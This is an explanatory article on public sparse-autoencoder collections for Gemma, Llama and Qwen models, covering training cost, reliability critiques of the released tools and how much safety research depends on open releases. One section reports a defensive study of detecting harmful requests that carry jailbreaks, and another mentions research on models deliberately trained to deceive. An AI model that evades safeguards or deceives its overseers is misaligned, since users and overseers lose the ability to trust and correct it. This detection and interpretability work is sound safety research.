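Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July, and the paper by Lieberum and colleagues followed in August. In each layer of Gemma 2, the team trained SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and the residual stream at the end of the layer. The MLP comes after the attention heads and processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP both add their results to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from one layer to the next.

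Most of the collection consists of SAEs in two widths for every site in the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers, and the 9-billion-parameter model, which has 42:

(2 × 3 × 26) + (2 × 3 × 42) = 156 + 252 = 408

The team added extra widths for a few layers, SAEs for three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, and a handful for the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model. It also released SAEs at several sparsity settings for each combination of model, site, layer and width, which brings the total to over 2,000. The CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone use and adapt the SAEs if they give credit. The Gemma 2 models come under a custom licence.

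Residual-stream SAEs increase the model's loss more than attention or MLP SAEs do, although their FVU is about the same. Lieberum et al. suggest that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP output is usually only a small part of it. In Qwen3, He et al. at Alibaba found that SAEs on the attention output increased the loss most. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one team recorded attention before the layer's final linear transformation and the other recorded it after.

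### What Gemma Scope cost

An SAE can have many weights even though it has few layers. An SAE with 131,072 latents for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 × 131,072 weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder. The total is about 940 million, roughly a tenth as many as the language model has.

Even so, one such SAE isn't very expensive to train. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds at this width. SAEs of this width trained on 8 billion tokens, so:

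8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 = 1,953,125 batches

1,953,125 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 87,900 seconds, or about 24 hours

Many university groups could use eight chips for a day to train one SAE, but they could not repeat this for over 2,000 SAEs, even though the narrower ones train faster. The whole collection took more than 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

It also took a lot of disk space. SAEs train on activations, so the team first had to run Gemma 2 over billions of tokens and record the results. For the residual stream at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model:

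8,000,000,000 tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes = 114,688,000,000,000 bytes ≈ 104 TiB

Lieberum and colleagues round the storage for each site to 100 tebibytes (TiB), where one TiB is 2⁴⁰ bytes, or about 1.1 trillion. The model has 3 × 42 = 126 sites, so it needs about 12,600 TiB, or 12.3 pebibytes (PiB) at 1,024 TiB each. Including the smaller model brings their total to about 17 PiB. The final figure was about 20 PiB because the widest SAEs needed 16 billion tokens and the team also stored activations from the 27-billion-parameter model and some spare data.

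Storing the activations meant the team didn't have to run Gemma 2 again for each new SAE. It was training SAEs of several widths and sparsity settings on each site, and wanted to be able to retrain them, so it would otherwise have repeated the same computation many times. It calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

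Reading the data fast enough was also a problem. One batch for the 9-billion-parameter model takes up 4,096 × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or 56 mebibytes. To supply a batch every 45 milliseconds, the disks have to deliver about 1.2 gibibytes per second for a single SAE. The team solved this by having several training jobs share a server that read the data from disk once for all of them.

Lieberum and colleagues say that a group should generate activations during training, instead of storing them, if it has limited disk space or slow disks, or if it already knows exactly which settings it wants. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) generated them during training. This collection, from Fudan University, contains 256 SAEs for one model, so it needed far fewer training runs.

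### Gemma Scope 2: following a computation across layers

An SAE describes the activations at one site. It can show that a latent for "this request is harmful" is active at layer 20, but not how earlier layers produced that activation. The sequel to Gemma Scope includes several tools for studying that process. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), calls it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI company so far.

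The collection covers ten models: Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. According to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer of every model has transcoders as well as SAEs at the same three sites as before. Each comes in two widths and two sparsity settings, and the transcoders also come in two designs, so each layer has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders. The team added more settings at four depths in each model, including residual-stream SAEs with about a million latents.

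A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but a different target. An SAE takes in an activation vector and tries to reproduce it. A transcoder takes in what enters the MLP and tries to reproduce what comes out. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, give its reconstruction error as:

error = ‖y(x) − ŷ(x)‖²

where x is the MLP's input, y(x) its real output, and ŷ(x) the transcoder's approximation. As in an SAE, only a few latents may be active.

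A researcher can then use the transcoder as a readable substitute for the MLP. If the researcher also holds the attention heads' behaviour fixed, the direct connection from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later one is linear, so a single number describes it. If that number is 0.4 and the earlier latent has an activity of 3, the earlier latent adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the later latent's score. By adding up such contributions, researchers can work out which earlier latents caused a later one to become active.

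The substitute can be less accurate, however. The original Gemma Scope had one set of transcoders, for the 2-billion-parameter model. They increased the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did with the same number of active latents. Earlier researchers had found the opposite in a small version of GPT-2. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including the newer model's different MLPs and an error in one of the two implementations, but don't settle on one.

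Gemma Scope 2 offers its transcoders with and without a skip connection. This is an extra table of weights that carries the input straight to the output:

ŷ(x) = W_dec · f + b_dec + W_skip · x

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, such as rotating a pattern or passing it on. The skip connection can handle that part, leaving the latents to handle the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that the skip connection improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, and the team's post recommends the versions that have it.

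#### Tools that span several layers

A model can also spread one concept over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer finds only part of it. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for several layers. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. Each latent takes its information from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer or later ones. Without this rule, a latent could use information from a late layer to reconstruct activations that the model had computed earlier.

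A cross-layer transcoder takes the inputs of the MLPs in all layers and approximates all their outputs with one set of latents. It can use a single latent where separate transcoders might need a near-identical one in each layer. The team tested this with attribution graphs, which show the latents that led a model to predict a particular token. On the example prompt they show, a cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than separate transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the prediction.

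These tools take a lot of compute because their decoders connect pairs of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the weights. That is probably why the collection has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. To save time, McDougall and colleagues started the multi-layer tools from latents in the single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer dictionaries gave many duplicates, so they picked latents layer by layer. Each time they picked one, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

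#### Changes to the training

The team also changed the loss. With the original penalty, it is hard to know in advance how many latents a given λ will leave active. The new penalty measures the distance from a target number L*:

penalty = λ × (2 ÷ L*) × (number of active latents − L*)²

With a target of 50 active latents, the penalty is 4λ at either 40 or 60, so training moves the count towards the target from either side. Another new penalty discourages latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

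Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, deals with a different problem, called feature absorption. In the worked example, the "French" latent did not activate on a French legal text because a more specific latent had taken its place. Someone who used the "French" latent to find French text would miss the document. Matryoshka training requires the SAE to reconstruct the activations with only the first part of its dictionary, then with a larger part, and finally with all of it. Because the early latents must reconstruct the activations without the more specialised ones, they tend to represent broad concepts. In its post, the team claims only that this helps reduce absorption.

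For the chat models, the team further trained the base-model SAEs on the chat models' own replies to prompts from two public datasets. Work on the first Gemma Scope had suggested that this shortcut would be good enough. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs, when used on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, added almost as little loss as SAEs made for that version. The gap in FVU was wider. The team guessed that chat training adds some new concepts that matter little for predicting the next token. Those concepts could be the important ones for safety researchers, who often study behaviour that appears only after chat training, so the extra training seems worthwhile.

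Google DeepMind says it stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, nearly five times the 20 pebibytes (about 22.5 petabytes) for the first collection. The tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, compared with hundreds of billions in the first collection.

### How the other collections compare

Three other teams have made collections for Llama and Qwen models. All three collections are smaller than Gemma Scope 2, and their differences affect what a researcher can do with them.

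| Collection | Models | Sites | Is the training text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Aug 2024) | Gemma 2: 2 and 9 billion parameters, three layers of the 27 billion; mostly base | Attention, MLP, residual stream; transcoders for the smallest model | No |
| Llama Scope (Oct 2024) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base | Attention, MLP, residual stream; transcoders | Yes (SlimPajama) |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Dec 2025) | Gemma 3: all five sizes, base and chat | Attention, MLP, residual stream; transcoders; multi-layer tools | No for base models; chat prompts are public |
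| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion; six base, one chat | Residual stream | No |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs (Jun 2026) | Qwen3 chat models: 1.7 and 4 billion, part of the 8 billion | Attention, MLP, residual stream; only the residual stream for the 8 billion | Yes (FineWeb-Edu) |

Qwen-Scope covers the widest range of designs. Two of its seven models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The widest dictionaries for these two have 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has numbers. The *Qwen-Scope* paper counts 14 groups of SAEs. Each group has one SAE per layer, which makes 544 SAEs in all. They cover only the residual stream, so researchers can see which latents are active after each layer, but not whether attention or the MLP activated them.

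Qwen-Scope also uses a simpler rule than JumpReLU to choose the active latents. Top-k keeps the k latents with the highest scores, here 50 or 100, and sets the rest to zero. Every token therefore gets the same number of active latents, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary. The Fudan group trained the Llama Scope SAEs with top-k and then converted them to JumpReLU. *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, a page on the SAE-browsing website Neuronpedia, describes one of these converted SAEs, which has 32,768 latents for the residual stream at layer 4.

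Public training text matters because an SAE can only learn concepts that occur in the text it trains on. Gemma Scope's SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the training text was mostly English, but outsiders can't check without access to that text. If a Llama Scope SAE lacks a latent for some concept, a researcher can search its training text, SlimPajama, to see how often the concept appears, and can train a new SAE on the same text with more examples added.

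Of the Qwen and Gemma collections, the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs would take the fewest resources to imitate. He and colleagues used 14 NVIDIA H20 chips and 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. Their training text, FineWeb-Edu, consists of educational web pages, so these SAEs learned from a chat model processing documents, while the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 learned from models answering users. The drawback is that concepts active mainly in conversation, such as refusal, may be rarer in the web pages, although the refusal latent that the Alibaba team found shows that they are not entirely missing. In their June 2026 paper, He and colleagues promised to release the code and weights "in the coming months".

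Each new model needs its own SAEs. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation presents Gemma Scope 2, made for Gemma 3, as the current version. David Chanin, an outside researcher, has made a start on the newer Gemma 4. His *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka SAE with about 131,000 latents for the residual stream at layer 30 of the 31-billion-parameter model.

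## How reliable are the released sparse autoencoders?

A released SAE saves many groups the work of training their own, but it gives them all the same errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a latent labelled "harmful request" responds to something else, such as rude wording. If three groups train their own SAEs and their errors are independent, the chance that all three have a wrong label is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all download the same SAE, the chance is 20%, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

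Groups that train their own SAEs with the same method would still share its flaws, but they would not share errors that come from chance in a single training run. Such errors seem to be common, and a released SAE usually comes from a single run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same Llama model and data from different random starting points. Only about 30% of the latents in one run had a close match in another. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments, on the middle layers of ten models, the figure was between 44% and 68%.

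### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses to check an SAE's latents against, but researchers can test whether SAEs help with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of the Google DeepMind team that made Gemma Scope, published such a test in March 2025. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests that contain a jailbreak (text meant to get round the model's safeguards).

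The SAEs' main competitor was a linear probe, which is about the simplest detector one can train:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, and the weights w and offset b are learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe replaces x with the activities of one or a few latents. The team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns.

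The team used 4,046 prompts for training, including harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak. To make the task harder, it added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that look harmful. Detectors were measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

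On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With Gemma Scope, this lowered the score by only 0.0009 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions therefore seem to lose information that helps a probe generalise.

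It is not clear why the SAEs did badly. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a combination of a few simpler concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the concepts may be there and the SAE may have missed or distorted them. The team also came to doubt that a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. For someone who needs a detector, the explanation matters little, because the linear probe works better and takes less compute.

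After this result and several similar ones from other groups, the team put less work into improving SAEs and turned to other subjects, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. It still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but not to transform interpretability, and it suspected that the field had over-invested in them. The team had built Gemma Scope and had hoped for a better result, which makes its negative finding more credible. Nine months later, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that SAE research was no longer a priority.

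### A test on 113 tasks

One task could be a bad fit for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Two members of the DeepMind team co-authored the paper, so the two studies are not fully independent, but the tasks and most of the methods were different.

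The study tested whether researchers would get better results if they added SAE probes to five ordinary methods. For each task, it chose the method that did best on some spare data, then measured how well that method did on fresh data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. They brought no average gain when training examples were scarce (as few as two) or when one of the two answers was rare.

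Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe in two other situations, where held-out data would be a poor guide for choosing between them. The SAE probe did worse on average when some training labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

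Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead of only its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong enough alternative.

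### Searching for something nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs argue that they are better suited to exploration than probes because they don't need labelled examples. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they can only use it to look for something they have already thought of.

Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and found that one responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected the data, which improved the linear probes as well, and doubted they would have noticed the problem from linear probing alone.

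Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems. In a dataset meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that responded mostly to punctuation was useful because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the official labels, and a majority vote of three language models judged 25% of those labels to be wrong. The team later reached the same conclusions without SAEs, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

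Even so, an ordinary probe gives one direction for each labelled dataset, while an SAE offers thousands of candidate patterns, many already described on Neuronpedia. That could matter a lot for safety, where the worst problem may be one that nobody has thought to label. But the evidence for using SAEs to find such problems is mostly individual cases, and a fair comparison is hard to run when nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

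### Do latents mean what their labels say?

Exploration only works if researchers can trust their descriptions of the latents. They usually write a description from texts that activate the latent, so they don't see texts that fit the description but fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such texts. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent.

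One study tested 2,061 of the roughly one million latents in a Gemma Scope SAE on new texts meant to resemble the examples that had originally activated them. Most did well, but of the 1,347 latents that were easiest to describe, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair tests, human judges compared 62 that had failed to activate the latent with the original examples. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that had activated the latent.

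Those failures are only about 6% of the easily described latents, but Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly four-fifths of the SAE's latents because those latents were too rarely active or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Wider SAEs also did worse on average. An inactive "harmful request" latent is therefore not enough to show that a request is harmless.

One known cause is feature absorption, which Matryoshka training addresses in Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind says the technique resolves certain flaws in the first collection. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some support for this, reporting much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. But *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which accompanies another release, warns of a different fault called feature hedging, in which a latent mixes concepts that tend to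 occur together.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested another hope, that a large enough SAE would find the model's true concepts, each with its own latent. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. When they moved latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one, many improved the reconstruction, which meant that those latents added something the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

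Large SAEs have the opposite problem, in that many of their latents combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the latent directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. To test these splits, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

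A researcher can't treat any released SAE as a complete list of what a model represents. Leask and colleagues still think SAEs may be useful. They suggest trying several widths to see which suits the task, and the Gemma Scope collections make this easy.

### How much do the standard scores show?

If an SAE has learned real concepts, it should do much better on standard tests than one whose directions are random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They found small differences between normal SAEs and versions with some weights restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against the normal SAEs' 0.90 on how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact without disturbing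 others.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the strongest of these versions is not very random. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.) Such a direction can still take on a large new component:

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

In Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder's directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But the fully fixed version could still do as well as a normal SAE at detecting concepts with a single latent. With tens of thousands of latents,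 one will often match a concept by chance.

The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two versions, where some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which uses the same top-k rule as Qwen-Scope, recovered 43%. Real activations may differ from these artificial ones in many ways, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its latents miss most of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

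Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The most stable scores varied by about 0.2% of their average, and the least stable in his main results varied by 23%. At some settings, two of the tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. When he compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

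Small differences on these tests are therefore poor evidence that one released collection is better than another. The most reliable test of quality used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

### When one direction dominates the score

Delisle and Tan found a problem with the reconstruction score itself, and measured it in released SAEs. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, often at the first token of a text. In many models, these are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction. If w is the share of variance along that direction, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into two parts:

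total FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in everything else)

Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the rest. Its total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so it seems to explain 97% of the variance. In an extreme case, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

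They then measured 44 released SAEs from four collections:

| Collection | SAEs measured | Total FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction | Median ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 24 | 12–29% | 13–39% | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (1-billion-parameter model only) | 12 | 5–26% | 11–36% | 2.1 |
| Llama Scope | 6 | 32–42% | 32–44% | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | 2 | 15–18% | 15–18% | 1.03 |

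The best Gemma Scope 2 SAEs look more than twice as accurate as the best from the first collection by total FVU, but the two collections look much more alike outside the dominant direction. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the collections, because the models and the numbers of active latents differ.

The Qwen-Scope SAEs are reliable only if tokens with extremely large activations are filtered out. Delisle and Tan tested six of the SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model. At layer 7, the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 100%, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. When they excluded the extreme tokens, about 0.8% of the total, FVU fell to between 21% and 24%. Alibaba had removed such activations during training but did not publish the cutoff. The SAEs seem to work normally on ordinary tokens, but a researcher who runs them on every token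 will get meaningless results for a few. Guessing the cutoff can also fail. At layer 30, a limit of ten times the median size removed the extreme tokens, but a limit of twenty times removed none.

The dominant direction can also mislead researchers about which latents matter. Researchers often look for important latents by switching each one off and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. When Delisle and Tan did this with their own SAEs for GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents in one training run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Many different sets of latents can add up to the same dominant direction, so each run finds its own set. The latents in a set also partly cancel each other out, so switching one off upsets this balance and makes the predictions much worse.

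The two Gemma 2 models were much less affected, with 87% and 92% of their most important latents recurring. This is reassuring for users of Gemma Scope, although Delisle and Tan measured it on SAEs they had trained themselves. Users of existing collections can also easily reduce the problem by leaving latents that point partly along the dominant direction out of the ranking. This removes at most 4% of latents, and it raised the share that recurred to at least 77.5% in every affected model. According to McDougall and colleagues, Gemma Scope 2 includes versions trained from different seeds for one setting at four depths in each model, so users can check whether a latent appears more than once.

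### Where opinion stands

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from studies measuring different things. An SAE latent may have an accurate description, or help with a task, without being part of how the model does that task.

Results also depend heavily on the details of the comparison. One study tested ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. Directions taken directly from the activations scored 84.5 and SAE latents scored 42.3, but the study applied the two methods to different layers. In a second study, SAE latents improved the classification of film reviews by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 points with another.

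Their practical advice is close to Smith and colleagues' conclusion. A researcher who knows what to detect should start with a well-tuned probe, and one who wants to control a model's output should try plain activation directions first. An SAE is more attractive when the same latents can help with many questions or reveal something unexpected.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a safer way to edit a latent. If a researcher replaces the activations with an edited reconstruction, the result mixes the effect of the edit with the SAE's reconstruction error. Adding only the change to the original activations avoids this:

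new activations = x + W_dec · (f′ − f)

where f is the original list of latent activities and f′ is the edited one. Even then, a successful edit may work through a route that the model does not normally use.

### What public release made possible

Kantamneni, Leask, Tian, Chanin, Delisle and their colleagues could test Google's SAEs because anyone can download them. If the collections had stayed private, they would probably have had the same faults, but outsiders could not have measured them. Much of what these researchers found concerns the SAE method itself, so it is also a warning to companies that train SAEs on their own closed models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet.

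This is a point in favour of release, but it has limits. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, as did Delisle and Tan to test which latents recur, because those tests required changes to the training. Public models and code were enough for that work. Smith and colleagues worked at the company that made Gemma Scope, so they could have run their test even if the company had not released the SAEs. Finding a fault also does not repair earlier studies that relied on the SAE unless someone repeats them with a different one.

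## How much safety research depends on these releases?

Researchers use Pythia and Gemma Scope a great deal, but heavy use does not show how much their research depends on these releases. If Google had kept Gemma Scope private, some of its users would have trained their own SAEs, some would have switched to Llama Scope or a linear probe, and some would have worked on another problem. Only part of the research that used Gemma Scope would be missing today.

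### Use and dependence

Citations and downloads are the easiest numbers to find, but neither directly measures how much research depends on a release. Many papers cite the Pythia paper as background without running a Pythia model. Download counts include automated downloads and don't record how the files were used, and a single download can serve a whole university.

The share of papers that run experiments on a release is more informative, though finding it requires reading the papers. Even that share measures only use, not counterfactual dependence, which is how much of the research would not have happened, or would have come later or been worse, without the release.

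The number of safety papers that use a model can be very different from the number that depend on it. In an invented example, 40 of 100 safety papers run their main experiments on one open-weight model. The table sorts those 40 papers by what might have happened if the developer had never released that model, and if no developer had released any weights.

| Outcome for the 40 papers (invented numbers) | Only this model missing | All open-weight models missing |
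|---|---|---|
| The authors use something else, with equally good results | 26 | 4 |
| The authors use something else, with weaker evidence | 6 | 8 |
| The paper comes out later | 5 | 10 |
| Nobody does the work | 3 | 18 |

In this example, 40% of the papers use the model, 14% depend on it in some way, and 3% would not exist without it. If all open-weight models were missing, 36% would be harmed and 18% would not exist, because most researchers who could have switched to another open model would have no alternative. Open-weight models can therefore be worth much more as a group than the sum of their individual values. If ten models were perfect substitutes, research would not depend on any one of them, but it could depend heavily on having at least one.

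The example also counts every paper equally, though any of the three lost papers might have started a line of research or had little effect on later work.

### Citations and downloads

The Pythia paper by Biderman and colleagues had 1,679 citations by 16 April 2026, according to the website UPDF AI. An unofficial copy of Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to the models they used, lists only 60 papers under Pythia, with entries up to June 2025. The list wrongly dates Pythia to 2000, and its tags are surely incomplete. The number of papers that ran experiments on Pythia is probably between 60 and 1,679, which is too wide a range to be much use.

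Download counts are even harder to interpret. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* had 526,447 downloads in the month before 28 July 2026. That is about 17,500 a day for one of the smallest models in the suite, which scores around chance on standard exams and which EleutherAI says is not meant for use in products. A researcher normally downloads a model once and keeps it, so automated programs probably account for most of the total. Over the same month, EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, one of the repeated runs from PolyPythias, had 21,831 downloads. Software developers who want a tiny model for testing have little reason to choose that one, so its count may be closer to actual research use.

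*Economies of Open Intelligence* has the same problem on a larger scale. The study covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Old models had suspiciously high totals even though the study used internal records that count each user at most once per model per day. One cause is vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses.

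To exclude automatic downloads, the study counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. This makes sense for most models, since better ones soon replace them, but it would reduce Pythia's total for 2026 to zero. Researchers often choose Pythia to compare their results with earlier work that used it, so for a research suite the rule also excludes real use.

Downloads can also undercount researchers. The Unity computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts has a shared copy, downloaded in April 2025, of eight models from the suite by Biderman and colleagues. Everyone with access to the cluster can use that copy without downloading it again. Because EleutherAI stores all 154 checkpoints as versions of one model, a researcher who fetched the whole set in a day would count once under the study's rule.

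The figures for Gemma Scope are more limited. In March 2026, Hugging Face listed eight models that cited the Gemma Scope paper by Lieberum and colleagues. In July it listed 133 that cited the Pythia paper by Biderman and colleagues, along with 325 small web applications. These counts are not directly comparable, because people who fine-tune Pythia often publish the resulting model, while people who study Gemma with an SAE usually have only a paper to publish. Others look up latents on Neuronpedia without downloading anything. The counts can also miss students. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, used the 2024 SAEs in its teaching material, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions plans to replace them with the new ones.

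The Gemma models themselves have far more downloads. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* gives a total almost half the one the Hugging Face study found for all 851,000 models, so Google must be counting downloads differently or including other websites. The total mixes safety research with uses such as an offline translator on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the share of downloads going to models whose developers had disclosed the available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Researchers now have many popular open-weight models to choose from, but a smaller share of them come with training data, so losing one fully open suite would do more harm to research that needs the data.

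### What researchers do with open models

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, comes closer to measuring the share of papers that use a release. Its developers started with accepted papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They ranked the papers by keywords in the abstracts and reviews, kept 972, and had a language model extract every claim about a model that already existed. This gave 1,026 findings, which they sorted by type of evidence:

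- An observational finding describes a pattern without measuring it against anything, such as a map of which parts of an image influenced an answer.
- A correlational finding compares measurements across models, layers or conditions, without changing anything inside a model.
- An interventional finding comes from changing something inside the model and recording the effect on its output, as in the refusal experiment on Qwen3.

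Most findings about both open and closed models were correlational. Most interventional findings came from open models, and almost none came from closed ones. The most studied language models were Llama, GPT and Mistral, so researchers often studied closed models too, but they could learn less about what caused those models' behaviour.

This result is partly true by definition, since outsiders can rarely change anything inside a closed model. It is still useful because it shows that researchers do intervene when they can, though even on open models only a minority of findings came from interventions.

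*Modelpedia* also leaves out much of the relevant work. It excludes claims about models trained or fine-tuned for the same paper, which rules out the pronoun experiment on Pythia and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Its keyword ranking gives extra points for interpretability methods and the names of popular models, so papers on the internals of well-known models are probably overrepresented. The catalogue covers only one conference, and it includes all of AI rather than just safety research.

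### How to count safety papers

There seems to be no census of AI safety papers that records which models each paper used and whether it needed those models. Running one would not be especially hard, and most of the difficulty would be in deciding what to include. Counting only conference papers would be misleading, because some of the best-known safety research appears on company websites and research forums instead. A fair census would draw on all of these sources and use a written rule for what counts as safety research.

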